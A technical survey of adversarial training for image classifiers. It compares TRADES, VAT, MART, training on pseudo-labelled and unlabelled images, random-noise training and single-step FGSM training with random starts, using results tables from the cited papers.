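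The TRADES penalty is the VAT loss with a stronger search for the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, because the gradient is zero at the clean input. It then takes ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. VAT holds the clean prediction fixed when updating the weights, whereas TRADES can also lower the penalty by moving the clean prediction towards the perturbed one.

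With $\beta = 1$, a wide network had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. Raising $\beta$ to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy to 56.61%. Mądry and colleagues' network had 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack.

### Changing only the search

TRADES differs from ordinary adversarial training in both the perturbation and the loss used to update the weights, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the perturbation. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the perturbation and the loss separately. The researchers trained the same wide architecture on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255, and kept the version of each network that did best on held-out images. The strong test in the table combines two adaptive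 forms of PGD with MultiTargeted. The last column gives results on the same test after training with 500,000 additional images.

| Loss in the weight update | Loss in the search | Clean | 40-step PGD | Strong test | Strong test, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on perturbed images | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Cross-entropy on perturbed images | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
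| Cross-entropy on perturbed images | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

In ordinary adversarial training, replacing the true label with the model's prediction in the search for perturbations lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points and raises clean accuracy by 3.4 points. This is similar to the trade-off that predicted-label perturbations seem to produce. With the TRADES loss, the drop in robust accuracy shrinks to 0.9 points. Ten repeated runs of the first row varied by about 0.2 points, so the 2.3-point difference is clearly more than chance.

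With the extra images, the order under TRADES reverses, and the label-free search leads by 0.5 points. That may be chance, but label errors are also a plausible cause. Another classifier labelled the extra images, sometimes wrongly, and the cross-entropy search relied on those labels.

In ordinary adversarial training, margin perturbations gave the highest robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, but accuracy was about six points lower under the stronger test. Gowal and colleagues attribute this drop to gradient masking. BETA also maximises a margin, but it runs a separate search for each wrong class, so it may not have the same problem.

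All these differences are small compared with the effects of data and network size. When Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget of ordinary adversarial training to 9.6/255, it reached 51.81%, almost the same as standard TRADES at 8/255. The extra images added 7.6 points to ordinary adversarial training.

### Training on unlabelled images

The network of Mądry and colleagues had almost perfect robust accuracy on its training images, but only about 46% on test images, where its clean accuracy was 87%. Most of its test errors under attack were therefore on images it classified correctly without the perturbation. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, concluded that adversarial training mainly needs more images to learn stable predictions. Measuring stability requires only the image and the model, so these images don't need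 labels.

They tried two methods. The first applies the VAT loss to unlabelled images, but replaces VAT's single iteration with PGD. The reference prediction comes from the network being trained, so it changes as the network learns. The second trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image. Adversarial training then computes perturbations from the pseudo-labels as it would from true labels, although the pseudo-labels may be wrong.

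On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 images and used another 32,000 without labels. Training on the labelled images alone gave 32.5% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. Combining their two methods for using unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% they obtained with all the labels. The PGD version of the VAT loss was the weakest of their methods, yet it beat an adapted form of VAT by 6.4 points, which suggests that a stronger search for the perturbation improves robustness considerably. Pseudo-labels did better than the PGD version when there were many unlabelled images.

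Carmon and colleagues developed a similar method, robust self-training, at the same time. It also uses pseudo-labels but trains with TRADES, so the pseudo-labels are used only in the loss on clean images, and the search for perturbations uses no labels. They selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Their network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Ordinary training on the same pseudo-labelled images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the gain required both the images and the perturbations.

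Adding more images did not always improve robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues also used Tiny Images, and their robust accuracy under MultiTargeted was 53.35% with 200,000 extra images but 48.99% with 500,000. They attributed the drop to images that belonged to none of the ten classes. With the smaller set, the gain over TRADES on the same architecture was only 0.77 points, and much of their best result of 56.30% came from a deeper network. Gowal and colleagues selected images from Tiny Images with a different classifier, and their robust accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 images to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with a million.

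### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2019

The best accuracies under attack have risen steadily. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network to 59.53%. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 65.88% with TRADES, a larger network, a smoother activation function, weights averaged over training, and the extra images. Without the extra images, they reached 57.20%. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a later copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. Its top two entries, both from 2023, reached 71.07% and 70.69%, each using 50 million synthetic images in training. The highest figure in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28%.

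These networks differ in data, size and architecture, so the rise is weak evidence about which perturbation works best. Ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART are still common starting points for new defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests all three with an added small module that rescales a network's internal activations. The module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% with ordinary adversarial training, a larger gain than Gowal and colleagues obtained on a different network by switching to TRADES.

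### Making a wrong prediction stable

A label-free penalty is low when the prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong. Suppose class 2 is correct in the three-class example, but the model predicts class 1. Of the four sign patterns, $(-, +)$ changes the prediction most and moves the input to the boundary between classes 1 and 2. VAT reduces the divergence by making the prediction at the perturbed input more like the original one, which raises the score of the wrong class.

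For a labelled image, the clean loss works against this. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class 2 is −0.64, while the penalty's gradient at the perturbed input is +0.12, so with equal weights the label has much more influence. An unlabelled image has no clean loss, so the penalty only reinforces the error. The problem is milder in TRADES because the penalty also acts on the clean prediction. Its gradient there is −0.11, which pushes towards class 2 and nearly cancels the +0.12 at the perturbed input, so the penalty mainly makes the two predictions more alike.

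Pseudo-labels are one answer to this problem. They come from a classifier trained only for accuracy, which usually makes fewer errors than a robust network, especially early in the robust network's training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adapts TRADES in the same way. For unlabelled images, it measures the divergence between the network's prediction on the perturbed image and the full set of probabilities from a normally trained model. Those probabilities stay fixed, so the network's own mistakes no longer affect them.

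Uesato and colleagues measured how much wrong pseudo-labels harm robustness. They used half of the CIFAR-10 training images to produce classifiers of varying quality, and took 4,000 images with true labels and 16,000 with pseudo-labels from the other half. When the errors were random, robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 1% to 20%, and it fell by less than 10 points when half of them were wrong. Even then, the network was 8.0 points more robust than the best one trained without the unlabelled images.

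Random errors are easier to tolerate than real ones, because a real classifier tends to repeat the same mistakes on similar images. Uesato and colleagues therefore also used labels containing the actual mistakes of weaker classifiers. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level for error rates between 7% and 23%. At 48%, the unlabelled images still added 6.3 points. These mistakes harmed ordinary training much more, reducing clean accuracy by nearly 0.8 points for each additional point of label error. The researchers argue that training on a wrongly labelled image still helps the network give the same answer when the image changes slightly, even though that answer is wrong.

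Carmon and colleagues analyse a simple model in which training on partly wrong pseudo-labels can still work. Two classes form Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and the classifier's weight vector is the average of each input multiplied by its pseudo-label. If a fraction $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the part of the average that points along $\mu$ is multiplied by $1 - 2e$, so an error rate of 20% leaves 60% of it. The rest of the average is noise, and Carmon and colleagues prove that it becomes too small to matter with enough unlabelled data. The weights then point in nearly the right direction, and this classifier's predictions depend only on that direction.

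Their experiments with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, also suggest that pseudo-labels work almost as well as true labels. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using the true labels for the same images gave 86.4%. But clean accuracy on this dataset is around 97%, so few of the pseudo-labels can have been wrong. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing to offset errors in the pseudo-labels and saw no improvement, which suggests that those errors were not the main obstacle.

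These results concern wrong labels during training. A stable but wrong prediction still counts as an error in every robustness test, so as networks become more stable, a larger share of their remaining errors comes from inputs they misclassify even without a perturbation.

MART's extra weight on misclassified examples could also make wrong predictions more stable, but its main loss and its search both use the true label. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, MART was about as robust as TRADES without extra images (51.93% against 51.91%) and less robust with them (58.25% against 59.45%). It also tended to mask gradients. One large MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger test. MART's apparent advantage over predicted-label training is also based on PGD results, so it may be partly due to gradient masking.

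Other methods use both the label and the model's prediction in the same training step. The simplest, in the fourth row of Gowal and colleagues' table, searches with the true label and then applies the TRADES penalty. It had the highest robust accuracy without extra images, at 52.76%. The three-class example suggests why. For the misclassified input, the true-label search picks $(+, -)$, which makes the model more confident in the wrong class. Penalizing that change counteracts the increase in confidence, whereas the label-free search leads VAT to preserve the original mistake.

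*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) uses pseudo-labels for the clean loss but searches for the perturbation without labels. The search maximises the KL divergence plus a second term, which moves the image's internal representation away from those of other images that the network currently puts in the same class. The search still depends on the quality of the current predictions, because this term compares a misclassified image with the wrong group.

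Wei and colleagues use a hybrid search that maximises the sum of cross-entropy and KL divergence, aiming to avoid perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class. The search needs a true label for every image. For the misclassified input in the three-class example, the sum is 1.39 for $(+, -)$ and 0.77 for $(-, +)$, so the search, guided by the true label, chooses $(+, -)$ and does not move the input back towards the correct class.

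Wei and colleagues' 7.8-point gain in robust accuracy over training on cross-entropy perturbations probably came mostly from differences between the training runs other than the divergence. When they varied the divergence's weight from 0.1 to 2, accuracy on both clean and attacked images changed only slightly, even though at a weight of 0.1 the search is almost a plain cross-entropy search.

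## What random noise does, and why it rarely stops an attack

VAT starts each search for a perturbation from a random vector. As a control, Miyato and colleagues trained networks with random perturbation training (RPT), which skips the search and penalises the change in prediction along the random vector itself. An older method adds noise to the training images and trains on the correct labels. For small noise, the two methods add nearly the same penalty to the clean loss.

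### The penalty that noise adds

Suppose the coordinates of the noise $\delta$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. To second order, the loss on a noisy image is

$$L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + g_y \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta^\top \nabla_x^2 L \, \delta .$$

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because $\delta$ has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different coordinates also average to zero, while each squared coordinate averages to $\sigma^2$. Only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace:

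$$\mathbb{E}_\delta \left[ L(x + \delta, y) \right] \approx L(x, y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \, \mathrm{Tr}\left( \nabla_x^2 L \right).$$

*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives this formula for Gaussian noise, but the derivation uses only the noise's mean and variance. The variance $\sigma^2$ is $\varepsilon^2$ for random signs ($\pm\varepsilon$ on each pixel) and $\varepsilon^2/3$ for noise drawn uniformly from $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, so uniform noise regularises a third as strongly as random signs with the same maximum size.

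With cross-entropy, the Hessian of the loss splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_x^2 L = H + \sum_j \left( p_j - e_{y,j} \right) \nabla_x^2 z_j .$$

$H$ is the label-free matrix from VAT, and the second part is zero inside each piece of a piecewise linear network, so the noise adds the same penalty for every label. In the three-class example, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is 0.656, so random signs with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ should add 0.0205 to the loss, which agrees with the exact average of 0.021.

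Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty that noise adds for networks trained on squared error. The penalty again has two parts. One is the sum of the squared slopes of the network's outputs, and the other multiplies the outputs' curvature by the error on each example. A flexible enough network trained on enough data learns to output the average target for each input. Its errors then average to zero, so the curvature part vanishes, apart from terms that are negligible for small noise. This leaves the sum of squared slopes, which is a Tikhonov regulariser, a standard kind of penalty that favours smooth functions.

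For cross-entropy, Bishop found that the same argument gives a penalty in which each squared slope is divided by $f(1 - f)$, where $f$ is the output probability. The penalty now depends on how confident the network is, so it is no longer a standard Tikhonov penalty. With two classes and a single output, it equals $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, which agrees with the formula above.

Bishop's argument applies at the minimum of the loss, but most of training happens away from it. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) argues that dropping the curvature part is not justified for modern networks, but its evidence concerns noise added to the weights. The objection is weaker for input noise, because even where the logits are linear in the input, they are nonlinear in the weights, which are multiplied together across layers. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian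 Noise Injections* (2020) extends the derivation to noise in the hidden layers of deep networks. It makes the same approximation but collects the discarded terms in an explicit remainder.

The first-order term, $g_y \cdot \delta$, also disappears only on average. Training normally uses one noisy version of an image per update, and this term is then usually the largest part of the change in loss. RPT avoids this source of variation because it penalises the divergence, which has no first-order term.

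### All directions or only the worst

RPT draws its perturbation $r$ uniformly from the vectors of length $\varepsilon$. Each of the $n$ coordinates then has a variance of $\varepsilon^2/n$. With $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ as the eigenvalues of $H$ in decreasing order, the average penalties for small budgets are

$$\text{RPT: } \; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n} \sum_i \lambda_i \qquad\qquad \text{VAT: } \; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \lambda_1 .$$

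Miyato and colleagues argue that a network is usually more sensitive in some directions than in others, so training should smooth it in the most sensitive directions rather than equally in all of them.

The factor $1/n$ may matter more. With $k$ classes, $H$ has at most $k - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so their sum is at most $(k - 1)\lambda_1$. At the same budget, VAT's penalty is therefore at least $n/(k - 1)$ times RPT's, which is 87 times on MNIST and 341 times on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of a random vector's length goes into directions that don't affect the prediction.

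A longer random vector can make up for this. On MNIST, it would have to be 9 to 28 times as long as VAT's perturbation, depending on how many eigenvalues are large. Miyato and colleagues allowed for this when they tuned the budgets for training on all the MNIST labels, searching from 1 to 50 for RPT and from 0.05 to 5 for VAT. VAT worked best at 2.0, so an equally strong RPT penalty would need a length of roughly 19 to 56. But a typical MNIST digit, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, has a length of only about 9. Noise that long hides the digit, and a second-order approximation around the clean image is no longer reliable.

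Miyato and colleagues concluded from their tests of power iteration that the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the second. If so, the sum of the eigenvalues is close to the largest one, and the two penalties are nearly proportional. RPT's main weakness would then be that it needs much larger perturbations to have the same effect, and smoothing the wrong directions would be a smaller problem.

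*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* makes a similar comparison for the Jacobian of the logits. Under an $L_2$ budget, the most damaging perturbation of a locally linear network lies along the singular vector with the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm combines all the singular values, so penalising it limits the largest one only indirectly. The paper predicts, from theory rather than experiment, that penalising the Frobenius norm would protect less well against iterated attacks than penalising the largest singular value directly. For squared error, Bishop's noise penalty is half the noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm of the output's Jacobian, so the prediction also applies to noise training.

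### RPT and VAT on ordinary test images

Miyato and colleagues compared RPT with VAT on three datasets. The table gives the test error on unaltered images, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Dataset | Labelled images | No perturbation | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% ± 0.06 | 0.84% ± 0.03 | 0.64% ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% ± 0.07 | 6.30% ± 0.04 | 5.81% ± 0.02 |
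| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58% ± 0.54 | 1.27% ± 0.11 |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% ± 1.30 | 1.36% ± 0.03 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41% ± 0.24 | 6.83% ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% ± 0.29 | 14.87% ± 0.13 |

In the last four rows, the networks also trained on unlabelled images. With all the labels, random perturbations achieved 57% of VAT's reduction in error on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. Both gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. The noise also took less computation, because it needed no gradient with respect to the input.

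RPT did worse than VAT in every row, but the gap varies. With 1,000 MNIST labels, the difference of 0.31 points is smaller than RPT's standard deviation and could be due to chance. On SVHN and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, RPT made about a quarter more errors than VAT, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

With only 100 MNIST labels, RPT made five times as many errors as VAT. Ten labelled examples per digit give little information about where the boundaries between classes should go, so the network has to learn them mostly from the unlabelled images. VAT's penalty is large for images near a boundary, where a small step changes the prediction most, and this pushes the boundary away from groups of similar images. Random steps seldom cross a nearby boundary, so RPT pushes it much less. RPT's results also varied widely between the three runs, each with a different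 selection of labelled digits.

The tuning may have contributed to this gap. For the MNIST experiments with few labels, the paper gives only one search range for the budget, from 0.05 to 10. If RPT was also limited to 10, its perturbations may have been too small to work as well.

Miyato and colleagues considered two explanations for VAT's advantage over RPT. Penalising the worst direction may be a better objective, or RPT may give noisier weight updates. RPT's perturbation points in a new direction each time, while one power iteration brings VAT's close to the same axis from almost any starting direction. They measured the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights, relative to the size of the average gradient. On MNIST, this ratio was up to three times as high for RPT as for VAT.

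Averaging over $N$ independent samples divides a standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$, so Miyato and colleagues gave RPT nine random perturbations per update and averaged the gradients. This brought RPT's relative variation down to VAT's level at the start of training. They also tuned the weight of RPT's penalty to $\alpha = 7$ and left VAT's at 1. Both methods used a budget of 2.0. RPT still had a higher error than VAT, and its network was less robust to VAT's perturbations.

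This rules out noisy gradients as the whole explanation but is less conclusive about the strength of the penalty. At equal budgets, the small-budget formula makes RPT's penalty at least 87 times smaller than VAT's, and a weight of 7 offsets only a small part of that difference. If strength were all that mattered, the best weight should have been much higher than 7. In the main comparison, Miyato and colleagues had fixed the weight at 1 and tuned the length of the noise. RPT fell short of VAT both times, but they did not report tuning the weight and noise length together.

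### Why noise misses the worst direction

The effect of dimension is easy to calculate for a linear model with output $w \cdot x$ and $n$ weights that all have magnitude $m$. An FGSM step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With random signs, each pixel contributes $+\varepsilon m$ or $-\varepsilon m$ with equal probability, so most of the contributions cancel. Their total has mean zero and variance $n \varepsilon^2 m^2$, so its typical size is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$.

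The ratio between the two shifts is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 518 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3. When the weights differ in size, the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is lower if a few weights are much larger than the rest. Uniform noise is weaker than random signs by a further factor of $\sqrt{3}$.

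Shifts much larger than the typical one are extremely rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability that random signs on an MNIST digit produce even half of the worst-case shift is below $e^{-98}$, or less than one in $10^{42}$. Drawing many perturbations and keeping the most damaging one helps little, because the best of a thousand draws would typically reach 3.2 times $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, far below the worst case of 28 times.

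The same calculation shows that noise training can succeed while providing little protection against worst-case perturbations. To tolerate random signs of size $\varepsilon$ in about 98% of draws, the linear model needs a margin of only about two standard deviations, or $2 \varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A worst-case perturbation of size $2\varepsilon / \sqrt{n}$ is enough to eliminate that margin. For MNIST noise with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, that is 0.018, a fourteenth of the size of the noise.

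Under an $L_2$ budget, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to reach the same flat decision boundary, because a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved this scaling for linear classifiers, with a constant that depends on how often the noise may succeed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat.

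They also studied attackers who pick a random subspace of $m$ dimensions and search it for the shortest successful perturbation. The required length is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the adversarial minimum. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the minimum. On ImageNet, where $\sqrt{d}$ is about 400, purely random noise would have to be about 400 times as long, so even a heavily restricted search is much more effective than no search.

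Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average perturbation length was within 10% of the predicted value. There is less evidence for a single random direction, where the proof requires a much flatter boundary. The paper illustrates this case with one photograph of a cauliflower, which a network classified as an artichoke only when the random noise was plainly visible.

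### Noise-trained networks under attack

Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated most of this argument in 2014. Because zero-mean noise averages out, they expected it often to leave the loss unchanged and in many cases to lower it. They described adversarial training as picking the hardest examples among the noisy versions of an image. In their MNIST control experiments, they used noise with the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbations, $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

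| Training | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random signs, $\pm\varepsilon$ per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM perturbations | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random signs reduced adversarial error by 3.2 points, about 4% of the 71.5-point reduction from FGSM training. Uniform noise did not reduce it at all. On the same dataset, RPT achieved more than half of VAT's reduction in ordinary test error, so noise alone provides a substantial part of the regularisation but almost none of the robustness. Random signs may have done slightly better than uniform noise because their variance is three times as large, but the 4.2-point difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

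The network with 17.9% error was trained on FGSM, the same weak attack used to test it, so the figure probably overstates its robustness. The test is more informative about training with noise, because a network that fails against one gradient step has little chance against many. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' noise-trained networks did slightly worse under FGSM than a normally trained one.

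Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, with PGD as the attack. The attack and the uniformly drawn noise had the same budget, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The "noisy" column gives the average accuracy over 100 random perturbations of each image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, PGD | MNIST, PGD |
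|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 2.72% | 0.01% |
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 2.08% | 5.23% |
| Most damaging random draws | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 3.11% | 26.03% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 44.89% | 94.45% |

Training on uniform noise made almost no difference to accuracy under PGD attacks, except for a small gain on MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because this training did not improve accuracy on noisy images either. The noise may have had too little influence on the network.

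The third row is a better control. It shows the researchers' own method, which draws several random perturbations of each image and trains on those with the highest losses. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way did learn to handle noise, losing only 0.05 points of accuracy on noisy images, compared with 3.07 for the normally trained network. Yet its accuracy under PGD was 0.71%, lower than with normal training. This is expected from the dimension argument, since the worst of several random draws is still far from the worst perturbation within the budget. The method did best on MNIST, which has the fewest input values and by far the largest budget.

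Adversarial training does protect against random noise. The loss on the worst perturbation is at least as high as the average loss over random ones, so lowering the worst-case loss also limits the average. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about uniform noise, and the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost only 0.23 points of accuracy on noisy images. Its clean accuracy was ten points lower, though, so the network trained on the most damaging random draws was much more accurate on both clean and noisy images. Noise training is therefore a serious alternative to adversarial training when images are degraded by chance and not by an attacker.

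Some researchers report more protection from randomness. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) draws a set of random perturbations for each training image once and reuses them throughout training. It reports higher robustness than standard training and higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. Standard training provides almost no robustness, so noise can improve on it and still be far less effective than PGD training.

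Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, found larger effects on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They added Gaussian noise to the internal activations of a small convolutional network and retrained the later layers. Under APGD with $\varepsilon = 0.10$, accuracy was 26% when the noise had the same variance in every direction and 54% when it varied most in the directions in which attacks had moved the activations. The amount of noise was the same, so its direction accounts for the difference.

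For the better result, Preble and colleagues measured the sensitive directions by attacking the original network, which requires a gradient search. They also measured how the activations moved when they added plain Gaussian noise to the images, which requires neither labels nor gradients. Noise shaped by these second measurements protected the network almost as well under APGD at $\varepsilon = 0.04$ (69% accuracy compared with 72%) and slightly better at $\varepsilon = 0.18$ (33% compared with 25%). A network's response to random noise evidently contains some information about its sensitive directions, because the layers amplify the part of the noise that lies along them.

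These results are consistent with the dimension argument, which compares noise and attacks of the same size. Preble and colleagues also tested ordinary Gaussian noise on the input images, and with a standard deviation of 0.45 it worked as well as shaped noise in the later layers against weak and moderate attacks. But this noise was much larger than the attacks, which changed each pixel by at most 0.2. They also left the input noise on during testing. Randomness in the network makes its gradients less reliable, so part of the measured robustness may be gradient masking. Shaped noise had a much smaller advantage against Square, an attack that does not use gradients. Stronger noise in the activations also significantly reduced accuracy on clean images.

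## Random starts in single-step adversarial training

Training on random noise alone gives almost no protection against a gradient attack, and training on FGSM perturbations alone often produces a network that PGD defeats on every image. Combining the two, by moving each training image to a random point within the perturbation budget and then taking a single gradient step from there, works much better than either.

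### The algorithm

The usual version, FGSM-RS, handles each batch as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation $\eta$ for each image, with every pixel value uniform in $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.
2. Compute the input gradient of the true-label loss at $x + \eta$.
3. Add a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of that gradient.
4. Clip the total change to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ at each pixel.
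5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image.

The perturbation is therefore

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]} \left( \eta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y) \right) \right).$$

A batch takes two forward and backward passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

Noise-only training would skip steps 2 to 4, which produce most of the increase in loss. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) recommends a step size of $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$. With that step, even a pixel that starts at the wrong end of its range finishes $0.25\varepsilon$ from its original value in the direction that raises the loss, and 62.5% of pixels reach the edge of the budget. If the loss were linear, the perturbation would on average raise it 86% as much as FGSM does, and noise alone would not raise it.

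### From a failed variant to fast training

Tramèr and colleagues tried a randomised single step in 2017. It moves each pixel by $\varepsilon - \alpha$ in a random direction and then by $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient, so the total change never exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained this way were still vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

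Wang and Zhang used uniform random starts in Bilateral Adversarial Training. Their six CIFAR-10 networks showed a similar benefit when the test attacks also started from a random point instead of the clean image.

| Training perturbation | FGSM, trained without random starts | FGSM, trained with them | 7-step PGD, trained without | 7-step PGD, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 68.6% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
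| Least likely class | 86.2% | 56.6% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | 73.0% | 70.2% | 40.3% | 48.4% |

A random start helps in training but makes a one-step attack a weaker test. For the network trained on true-label steps with random starts, starting the attack at a random point raised accuracy by 7.8 points under FGSM but only 1.6 points under seven-step PGD. Wang and Zhang also found that one-step training still produced gradient masking at budgets of 12 or 16, so they used two steps on ImageNet.

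The random start was one of several parts of Wang and Zhang's method, but Wong and colleagues made it their main result. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
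| FGSM from a random point, $\alpha = \varepsilon$ | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| 7-step PGD with the same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| 7-step PGD, 2017 recipe | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This is true if FGSM is compared with the 2017 figure for PGD training, which comes from a different architecture and a weaker test. But PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points more robust than FGSM training.

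Most of the time saved also came from changes other than the single step. The 2017 recipe took about 83 hours on their hardware to reach 45% robust accuracy. A cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic cut this by a factor of about 280, to 17.5 minutes, with PGD still in place. Replacing PGD with the single step cut it by a further factor of about 2.8, to 6.3 minutes.

On ImageNet, the method trained a network to 43.4% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ in 12 hours. "Free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, took 52 hours to reach 43.3%. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues used networks small enough for an exact search for adversarial examples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 96.8% of test digits were provably safe with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training, so gradient masking cannot explain that result.

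### What a collapse looks like

The two zeros in the FGSM rows are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong and colleagues introduced. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse around epoch 23 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
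| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in that region. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so a single step found perturbations almost as harmful as PGD's. After the collapse, the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in unrelated directions.

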